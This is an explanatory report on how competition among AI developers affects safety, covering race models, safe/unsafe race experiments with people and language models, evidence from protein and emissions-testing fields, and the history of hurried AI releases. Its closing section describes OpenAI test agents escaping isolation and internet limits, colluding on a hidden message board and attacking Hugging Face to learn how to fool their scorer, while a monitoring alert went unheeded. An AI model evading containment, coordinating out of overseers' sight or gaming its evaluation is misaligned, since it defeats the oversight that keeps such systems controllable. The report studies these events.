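Polborn, who co-wrote that working paper, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, every developer decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any developer crosses a danger threshold whose location nobody knows, everyone suffers. All the developers end up equally loose, because anyone stricter than the loosest rival gives up strength without making the world safer. Recklessness is worst with two developers and declines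 as more join, most clearly when the prize is small compared with the loss.

The two results differ because the models differ on when a developer's haste does harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins. With ten teams, each wins a tenth of the time, so it gives the danger little weight. With μ = 2, enmity 1 and no information, their formula gives a risk of zero for two teams, 33 per cent for three and 60 per cent for five. In Polborn's model, a developer that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's endangers the whole world whether or not it wins. Adding rivals barely changes that danger but makes it less likely that a little extra strength will decide the contest.

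Even then, Polborn's formula implies that a third developer increases the pressure to be reckless if winning is worth more than avoiding the catastrophe, and reduces it if winning is worth less. Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception to their rule. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra teams make a disaster less likely because a weak and desperate team is less likely to win.

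The assumption that fits AI depends on the danger. If the worry is that the first superhuman system will escape control, the winner's precautions matter most. If the worry is that a released model will help someone build a biological weapon, the least careful developer determines the risk, even if it trails the leaders.

Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can cause premature releases, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost. A company that expects to copy the leader within a few months has some reason to let the leader go first and make the early mistakes.

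### What one more month costs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how large a reduction in danger would persuade a developer to arrive one month later. The model covers what Gan calls a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

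Each developer uses a fixed share of its computing power for research that makes models more capable, another 5 per cent for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do. Keeping a powerful model in use carries some danger every month, and training a stronger one adds more, because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Safety research gradually reduces both dangers. A month's delay therefore gives developers more safety knowledge at every later stage, but it also adds a month of danger from the models they already have.

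Gan calls the net benefit of an extra month of delay the value of a month, *V*, and measures it in hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not yet occurred. The total hazard over the whole takeoff period is *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). If *V* is 1 per cent, an extra month of delay lowers *H* by 0.01.

Suppose three evenly matched developers are racing and one of them considers slowing down by a month. It weighs three things:

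1. **Less danger.** Each developer accounts for a third of the hazard, so if one slows down alone, the total falls by only *V*/3. With *N* developers it falls by *V*/*N*.
2. **Later rewards.** Money that arrives a month later is worth a little less. Gan sets this discount, *r*, at 0.25 per cent a month.
3. **A smaller chance of the prize.** Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by exp(κ). Gan's κ is 0.075, so the odds rise by about 8 per cent. For one of three equal developers, falling a month behind lowers the chance of winning by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. In Gan's baseline the prize is worth three times as much as the company without it. Call these values 3 and 1. The developer then expects 3 × 1/3 + 1 = 2 on average, and loses 3 × 0.017, or about 0.05, by slowing down. That is 2.5 per cent of what it expects.

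The developer accepts the delay only if *V*/3 is at least 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 per cent, so *V* must be at least 8.25 per cent, which Gan rounds to 8.3.

For any number of developers, the condition is *V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In the example the prize is 3 and the three companies are worth 1 each without it, so π is 3/6, or 0.5. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the point at which racing developers stop slowing down:

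*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

With Gan's numbers, *Nr* is 0.75 per cent (3 × 0.25 per cent) and κ(*N* − 1)π is 7.5 per cent (0.075 × 2 × 0.5).

Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, all the developers arrive a month later, so nobody loses ground and the hazard falls by the full *V*. The only remaining downside of delay is the discount, so they should keep slowing down until *V* = *r*, or 0.25 per cent, which is one thirty-third of the racing threshold.

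That difference is large enough to make developers reject delays that would help them. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 25 per cent, and a month's delay by all three developers would raise it to 27 per cent, *V* is about 7.7 per cent. Each developer would refuse to delay for a month alone, although all three would accept a joint delay.

Gan's results for different numbers of developers are as follows.

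| | Threshold for *V* | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing developers | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule maximises the companies' joint profits and leaves out losses to anyone else, so the 69 months are what the companies would choose if they could choose together. They would do almost no capability research at first and finish mainly because computing power kept growing. After 69 months there would be nearly 3,000 times as much computing power, and 0.06 per cent of that is about three times what racing developers use at the start. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the best outcome would be a 30-month takeoff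 and a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

One developer slowing down alone achieves only about a quarter of what the common rule does. Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which leaves speed to each company, will not slow the race. Better safety research also helps less than one would expect, because developers respond by going faster. When Gan makes safety research 25 per cent more productive, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 per cent if developers keep the same speed, but only to 66 per cent if they speed up.

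### Publishing everything at once

In Gan's model, developers would slow to the same pace as under the common rule if they all published all their capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each developer's research would also advance the whole industry, so a developer deciding whether to do more would weigh all the danger its work added against all the benefit of arriving sooner. The condition becomes *V* = *r* again, without any limit on research.

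This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, for whom information makes a race more dangerous. But in their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are without being able to catch up. A company that sees a rival's test score learns that it is behind, but if it also gets the rival's method, it catches up. Partial openness may be the worst arrangement, since it shows everyone how close the race is while leaving something to win.

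In practice, publication falls well short of what Gan requires. Companies usually release open-weight models after training them, and the parameters don't reveal everything about how to build the next model. Gan notes that even a short delay brings back part of the contest, that developers could keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. Anthropic withheld most of METR's strongest evidence, which shows how far a leading company is from wanting to publish its methods.

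Gan's model also leaves out a drawback of publication, which is that pooling research could speed everyone up. It averages the developers' research, so three developers who pool everything advance no faster than one working alone at the same share. In practice, three teams would make different discoveries and could build on each other's. Publication would then remove the reason to race while making each hour of research more productive, and the model can't show which effect would be larger.

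### How much of this depends on the assumptions?

The 75 per cent probability of catastrophe in Gan's model is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries 25 per cent. At 25 per cent, a racing developer accepts a month's delay if *V* is at least 1.7 per cent, about seven times the threshold under a common rule. The race then adds 21 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, compared with 69 under the original assumption.

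The size of the contest is also partly assumed. Gan assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then chooses κ to produce that result. At that speed, *V* is 8.3 per cent. Discounting and shared danger account for 0.75 per cent, so the contest must account for the rest. This inference is sound only if developers believe the danger is as great as Gan assumes.

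Developers who think catastrophe is unlikely may hurry even without a prize for coming first. With a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe, *V* at the same speed is 0.63 per cent, which is below the 0.75 per cent threshold that would remain if there were no contest. Developers who thought the risk was 10 per cent would therefore go at least as fast as Gan's racing developers even if coming first brought no reward. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, *V* is 0.31 per cent, and even companies acting together would have little reason to slow down. So we can't tell from the speed of AI development alone that companies are trapped in a race, because they might just be less worried than their critics.

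The share of the problem that the contest explains also depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. If Gan first stops the prize from rewarding speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the possible improvement. If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger it creates, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest after that contributes only 39 per cent of the improvement. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. When a developer counts only a third of the danger, every private benefit of speed weighs three times as much relative to that danger. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 per cent of the improvement. With the lower starting risk of 25 per cent, the average is 44 per cent, so the danger that developers don't count matters more than the contest.

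Gan also leaves customers' payments out of what developers try to maximise. Including them could change the result in either direction. Chips that are serving customers can't do research, so a profitable product gives a company a reason to do less research. But a better model attracts more customers, and when leads last only months, a company loses sales by waiting. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), includes customers, but it models a single developer under a regulator, with no race. In that model, moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any capability.

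The most important assumption may be that delay makes AI safer. If safety research made no progress over time, a slower takeoff would only mean more months with dangerous systems in use. *V* would be negative, and even developers acting together would go as fast as they could. A short takeoff creates a milder version of the same problem. If it lasts nine months, the same total danger is concentrated in half the time, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk.

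The most robust finding is that rivals who share a danger and compete for a prize go faster than they would if they chose together. It requires only that delay has some value and that no developer bears all the harm its haste causes. In every model that varies how decisive the contest is, a more decisive contest makes the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, halving the decisiveness parameter κ lengthens the takeoff from 18 to 29 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 49 per cent. In Polborn's model, a sufficiently decisive contest makes every developer abandon all the restrictions it can, even when winning is worth almost nothing compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

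The effect of adding competitors is much less certain. Gan's table assumes that each new developer takes a smaller share of a fixed total danger. If each instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the pressure on each developer is greatest when there are three, and beyond that they may do less research as their number grows. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, from one developer to five, but after the third it rises only because there are more sources of danger. The numbers of months and the probabilities of catastrophe are illustrations, not forecasts.

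### What liability and reputation would change

In the main calculations, a developer pays no extra penalty for causing the disaster itself. Courts could change that by holding developers liable. If liability were perfect, each developer would count all the danger from its own research. Gan's figures suggest that the threshold for accepting a month's delay would then fall from 8.25 to 2.75 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 33 per cent, even though developers would still be competing.

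Liability is weaker in practice because a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody can sue after a catastrophe that has destroyed the courts. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a partial answer. The same failure of control could cause either a survivable accident or extinction, and a developer can't tell in advance which. A developer that must pay for survivable accidents therefore has reason to take precautions that also make extinction less likely. This works less well for developers who expect the winner to be powerful enough to ignore lawsuits, a belief Raskin attributes to some of the people in the race.

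Reputation can reduce the reward for arriving first. If customers prefer to wait for a tested product, a month's head start improves a developer's odds by less, which means a lower κ in Gan's model. This requires customers to notice who was careless and be willing to leave. They are more likely to leave over leaked data or a chatbot's bad medical advice than over a danger that hasn't yet materialised. If they blame the whole industry for one company's accident, the careful developer loses as much business as the hasty one and gains nothing from having given up its lead.

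## What do experiments and other competitive fields show?

Race models predict that rivals will move faster than they would if they decided together. Researchers can't compare the AI industry with and without competition, so they have instead put people and language models into small artificial races, and have measured haste in real fields where they can score the quality of the work.

The artificial races offer only weak evidence that people take risks because a rival does. The evidence from real fields is stronger but mixed. Scientists who expected competition hurried and produced worse results, and garages with more rivals nearby let more polluting cars pass their tests. But car dealers with more rivals kept more cars in stock.

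### A race for a two-pound prize

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, describes a game in which pairs of strangers ran rival technology companies. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player whose company was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

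In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. At the end, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, while losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk.

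These rules make taking a small risk very attractive. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe gets 9 points from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who chooses unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, with only a 10 per cent chance of losing it. That player expects about 99 points, while one who chooses unsafe every time expects only about 12. When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, there is hardly a dilemma, because two players who are always unsafe expect 61 points each, slightly more than two who are always safe.

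After the first round, people chose unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The results did not support either of the predictions the researchers had made before collecting any data, which were that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose unsafe. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and risk level was not all that set it apart, since 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a 60 per cent maximum risk.

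The rival's last move predicted players' choices better than the level of risk did. In the main analysis, players had roughly twice the odds of choosing the unsafe option if their rival had just done so. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, the odds rose by only about a third, and that rise could have been chance. Some pairs may have settled into reckless play early and stayed there, which would look much like retaliation in the data.

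The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in the other. Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate went in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to choose unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Losers also faced no setback, so the rules themselves gave anyone who was behind less to lose by taking risks, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

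The experiment also can't show how much competition increases recklessness, because every player had a rival. Unsafe development paid more in every round, so some people might have chosen it even when playing alone.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested language models on the same game, with the same steps, prize and risks that the human players faced. Seven models each played 30 two-player races, and their choices in the first five rounds varied greatly.

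| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Since the rules were identical, the incentives of this race alone can't explain how recklessly a player behaves. This gives some support to the view that the character of a company's leaders matters, though players only chose between two buttons, which is much simpler than running a company.

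People's play varied far more than any single model's. Pham and colleagues identified eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the human players, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two. GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option almost exactly as often as people did, but about half of its games fit none of the patterns.

The models also reacted to different things. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on the gap between the players, and two Gemini models' choices depended most on the stated risk. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, much as the falling-behind account predicts. But when the prompt gave the company's executive a strong appetite for risk, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option more often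 when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent).

The models may not have understood the game. The researchers tested understanding in a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. Language models are therefore poor stand-ins for executives, but the models' choices would matter in their own right if companies let AI agents decide how much testing to do.

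### What small stakes leave out

People competing for a £2 prize chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time, so people can take risks in a race without a trillion-dollar valuation at stake or a theory about superintelligence. But we can infer almost nothing from this figure about how often an AI company would cut corners. People who would never risk their employer's future may still gamble £2 for fun, and lawyers, engineers and regulators can object to a company's decisions.

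Companies could also be more reckless than the players because an AI accident can hurt people who had no say in the matter, whereas a setback in the game hurt only the person who took the risks. But the players were anonymous and couldn't negotiate, while the heads of AI companies know one another and can make agreements. Better evidence has to come from people whose careers depend on the race.

### The race to publish protein structures

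Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this field to measure how racing affects quality. Most structural biologists grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and adjust a model of the protein until it fits the data. Spending longer on the crystal or the model can improve the result, but it also gives another team more time to publish first.

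Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, keeping only the first structure of each protein. They needed to measure three things:

- **Expected reward.** They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only what a researcher could have known at the start, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it.
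- **Haste.** They counted the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the finished structure. This leaves out the time spent growing the crystal, so they treat their results on speed more cautiously than those on quality.
- **Quality.** They combined three technical scores for the sharpness of the data, the fit of the model and the number of implausible angles in it. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so scientists can't inflate them.

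Among ordinary laboratories, protein structures at the 90th percentile of expected reward were about 60 per cent more likely than those at the 10th to have two teams working on them at once. Structures typically took 1.8 years to finish, but scientists finished the high-reward ones about two and a half months sooner than the low-reward ones. The high-reward structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a structure from the middle of the ranking to about the 24th percentile.

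The most important proteins therefore got some of the worst work. But important proteins might also be harder to solve, which would produce the same pattern without any racing. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each protein, which strongly predicts quality, the effect shrank by only about 10 per cent. Most of the drop in quality also remained when they compared projects by the same lead scientist, so it isn't mainly due to careless scientists choosing glamorous proteins. In that comparison, though, the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

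Hill and Stein's best check of whether promising proteins are simply harder to map is a comparison with scientists who had little reason to race. Publicly funded structural-genomics consortia set out to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, against 83 per cent for other laboratories. The quality of the consortia's work also fell on promising proteins, but by much less than at other laboratories, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. The difference was 0.4 standard deviations, and the other laboratories also sped up by about four months relative to the consortia. Hill and Stein treat 0.4 as a cautious estimate of the effect of competition, since the consortia may have felt some competition too.

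Human proteins provide another test because their medical uses attract more competitors, but they are no more complex than other proteins. Hill and Stein estimate that the extra competition cut the time researchers spent on them by about two months and lowered the quality of the work by 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate is sound only if competition is the only reason the quality of work on human proteins differs, which nobody can prove.

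Hill and Stein surveyed structural biologists, randomly telling some that a rival was almost certainly working on the same project and others that nobody was. Among the 309 who replied, those told of a rival expected to take 11 months, while the others expected to take 17. Those with a rival said they would cut their checks by only about 3 per cent overall, and by 5 to 10 per cent for repeating key experiments or running new ones. These figures may be too low, since people may not like to admit how many checks they would skip. A larger survey found the same tendency to hurry in every other field it covered, from ecology to social psychology, though fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted completed it.

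### What the haste cost

Poor structures can limit later research. By one published standard, about 35 per cent of the ordinary laboratories' structures were too blurred for designing drugs. Later teams made up about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, but usually had to start again with a new crystal. In Hill and Stein's example, a scientist could produce a good structure in a year or a worse one in six months. If a second team then spends a year improving the worse one, the two teams have spent eighteen months on a structure the first could have produced in twelve.

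Hill and Stein estimate that such repeat work has cost a total of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. But racing also made results available a few months sooner, which can be valuable when the protein belongs to a new virus.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that races in structural biology are not winner-take-all, and that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish. These scientists still hurried, so a moderate advantage for the winner is evidently enough to make people rush.

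### When customers want the wrong result

Competition can lower standards even when there is no reward for being first. In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much, and the state fixes the price of a test at about $11 or $27, depending on the area. A garage that fails a car risks losing the owner's repair business, which can be worth more than $2,000 a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 and found that garages with more rivals within 0.2 miles passed cars more often.

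Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so this means that a little over 1 per cent of the cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times as large an effect.

Garages cluster in cities, where cars might differ, so Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's age, mileage, make and model, and for the neighbourhood. They also looked at cases where competition should make no difference. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages, or for cars built from 2001 onwards, which were harder to pass fraudulently. All of these results together are hard to explain unless garages were passing cars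 improperly to keep customers.

New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. This seems to be better evidence that competitors in a weak position cut corners than the two-pound game is. But new garages were stricter to begin with, and the estimates imply that they became more lenient than established garages only when they had five or more close rivals.

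### When competition improves quality

Car dealers also compete for local customers, with better results. Bennett and colleagues cite Olivares and Cachon (2009), who found that dealers with more competitors kept more new cars in stock, with smaller increases for each additional competitor up to about the eighth. Matsa (2011) found that supermarkets also kept more in stock when they faced more competition. Shoppers who find an empty shelf can go elsewhere, so a shop that lets its stock run down loses sales. The evidence is mixed, though, since other studies of factories and retailers found that competition was associated with lower stocks.

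The cases differ in what customers can see, who suffers from poor work and whether it pays to be first.

| | Can customers judge quality? | Who suffers from poor work? | Does it pay to be first? | What competition did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car dealers' stock | Yes | The buyer, and the dealer who loses a sale | Not especially | Improved it |
| Emissions tests | Yes, but many want a false pass | People who breathe the air | No | Made it worse |
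| Protein structures | Experts can | Later researchers | Yes | Made it worse |

Three cases can't establish how much each condition matters, but the comparisons within the studies help. The consortia had much less to gain from being first than other laboratories doing the same work, and the quality of their work held up better. The garages with no outside customers ran the same tests without fear of losing business, and competition did not make them lenient. Biologists could see one another's scores and still rushed, so visible quality alone is not enough. Competition improves quality when customers can see the quality, want it and can switch to another seller if they don't get it.

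### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

AI customers can judge some kinds of quality well. A programmer soon notices if a model writes broken code, and a business can run two models on the same work and compare the results. Competition should make AI better in these respects, and cheaper, as it does for car dealers' stock. Developers can also compete on price, which New York's garages could not, so quality is not their only way to win customers.

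Customers can't easily tell whether a developer spent enough time looking for dangerous behaviour before releasing a model, or whether the model would help someone build a weapon. They may also choose a model because of a harmful trait, such as flattering its users or refusing nothing, just as car owners prefer a test that wrongly passes their car.

Developers bear some of the harm their models cause. A developer will lose business if its model leaks a client's data or deletes the client's files. It has much less to lose when a user commits fraud or a cyberattack against a stranger. In those cases AI is more like emissions testing, where the harm falls mainly on outsiders, than car sales, where it falls mainly on the buyer.

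AI companies also benefit from being first, although leads last only months and a company that comes second can still win customers with a better or cheaper model. The protein races suggest that even this limited advantage is enough to cause haste. Haste makes AI less safe only if more time would steadily produce better work, a condition that Hill and Stein identify. This is plausible for testing, where another month lets a team try more attacks on a model. It is less certain for research into making models trustworthy, where progress may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet.

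AI also differs from protein research in how easy rushed work is to repair. When a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can often patch a flaw within days, and far more cheaply than a laboratory can grow a new crystal. For flaws like these, releasing early and fixing problems later may be reasonable. It is a bad choice for an open-weight model with a dangerous ability, because the developer can't take back copies that others have already downloaded.

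## Has rivalry hastened AI releases and shortened testing?

The case that competition between AI developers has done harm would be strong if a company moved a release earlier because of a rival, it cut testing to meet the new date, and the release then caused a harm that more testing would probably have caught. Any one of these can happen without the others. A company can hurry by putting more people on the work and still test as much as before, or it can cut testing and happen to cause no harm.

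Companies have hurried releases because of rivals several times since 2022, and people inside OpenAI have described testing that shrank from months to days. But no public case clearly shows rivalry, shortened testing and an accident together. The best-documented AI accident of 2026 involved a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Afterwards, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, although each risked falling behind competitors by doing so.

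### ChatGPT and the replies to it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times later reported that some OpenAI executives had feared a rival would release a chatbot first, and that staff had ChatGPT ready thirteen days after getting the go-ahead. They built it on an older model, and outside developers could already use similar models, so the hurry probably added little danger. This case shows only that rivalry hastened a release.

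OpenAI's rival Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI started one anyway when it released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. By then, ChatGPT was on its way to becoming the chatbot that most people had heard of. In the payoff table for two developers, this is the case where one is careful and the other is fast.

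Google declared a "code red" because ChatGPT might threaten its search business, as Goldman (2025) recalled in Fortune. It announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented one inside its Bing search engine the next day. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April, Bloomberg reported that Google employees had called Bard "a pathological liar" in internal tests, and that a manager had overruled colleagues who thought it wasn't ready. The manager replied that senior leaders had made the decision after seeing the risks. On either account, Google's staff had found the problem before the launch, so more testing would have changed little unless somebody was willing to act on the results.

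Bing comes closer than any other early case to showing all three. Within days of its release, users found that long conversations could turn its chatbot hostile or strange. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft then limited conversations to five questions each. Testers would probably have found the fault by holding long conversations. Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release for another five weeks. Microsoft was plainly competing with Google, and its chief executive said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance. But there is no good evidence that Microsoft dropped any tests to meet its release date, and the harm was mostly embarrassment.

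### From six months to a few days

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. It launched the next major version, GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that employees had squeezed a new set of safety tests into about a week, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

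If the report is right, GPT-4o is good evidence of shortened testing. The evidence that competition with Google was the reason is mainly the date. It is even harder to find a harm that longer testing would have prevented. OpenAI did withdraw a version of GPT-4o for excessive flattery, but that behavior came from an update a year later, so it can't be attributed to the testing that week in May.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI systems behave as intended, resigned in the same month. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an opinion piece by someone in a legal dispute with the company, quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint is evidence that OpenAI neglected safety, but weaker evidence that competition was the reason, since a company without rivals might also prefer new products to safety work.

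The most direct evidence of shorter testing is a Financial Times report from April 2025. According to City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, OpenAI was giving evaluators days to test new models, sometimes less than a week. Some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the model in question was o3, that testers complained of too few resources, and that sources attributed the hurry to a wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

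This case shows the first two things, though the evidence comes from anonymous sources. Someone who had tested GPT-4 also told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, so testers with a week would have missed them. But nobody has traced a particular injury or crime to something that longer testing of o3 would have found.

That absence is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a model gives a criminal slightly better instructions, the victim will probably never learn that AI was involved. The dangers that worry testers most are also rare. If shorter testing raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, the most likely result after three years would still be no disaster.

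### The "code red" of December 2025

Google released its Gemini 3 model in mid-November 2025. Two weeks later, and three years after Google's own alarm, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Goldman reports that OpenAI planned to move resources to ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising.

The Verge (2025) reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2, its next model, later in December but moved the date up to the 9th because of competitors. It came out on the 11th. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the model was a direct result of the code red. Both accounts can be true, because no company develops a frontier model in ten days, but it can release a nearly finished one a week or two early.

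According to the news story *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model. They may have wanted a better product rather than more safety testing, so the code red is evidence that competition with Google hastened the release, but not that it shortened safety testing.

The code red also shows that a company can fear more harm from a rival than it suffers. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reported that Google's model had hurt ChatGPT less than Altman feared and that OpenAI expected to end the code red in January. Such declarations weren't rare. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company used them to focus staff on one goal. Under the memo, OpenAI also delayed advertising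 in ChatGPT, which many users would count as a benefit of competition.

The dates of OpenAI's main releases show how quickly models were arriving by then.

| Model | Release | Time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 7 weeks |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 16 weeks |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 14 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 weeks |
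| GPT-5.3-Codex | early February 2026 | 8 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | by 23 October 2026, after a delay | not comparable |

The last gap is not comparable to the earlier ones because OpenAI released other models in between, and it had reached version 5.6 by July. Other developers were also releasing models quickly. Google released Gemini 3 six days after GPT-5.1, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days after that.

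Short gaps between releases don't mean short testing. Several teams can work at once, so a model released four weeks after the last one may have spent months in preparation. It may also be a small change that needs fewer new tests. Companies may launch at similar times without reacting to one another, because they all buy similar chips and like to launch before the holidays. The Verge notes that OpenAI's dates also move because of development problems and a shortage of servers. The table is consistent with a race, but one would need to know how long each model spent with its testers to tell whether testing was shortened. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports a specific complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, in which a watchdog claimed that the model's release broke California's new AI safety law. OpenAI disputed the claim.

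### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was measuring how well its models could attack software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions.

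Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they seem to have attacked mainly for clues about how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check whether they had reached their answers by the intended route, but it did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

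OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service within days, incidentally erasing the message board, and restarted the tests. The people who handled the outage did not know what the other team had seen in May. The agents set up a new board almost at once, and the intrusion into Hugging Face followed within the week.

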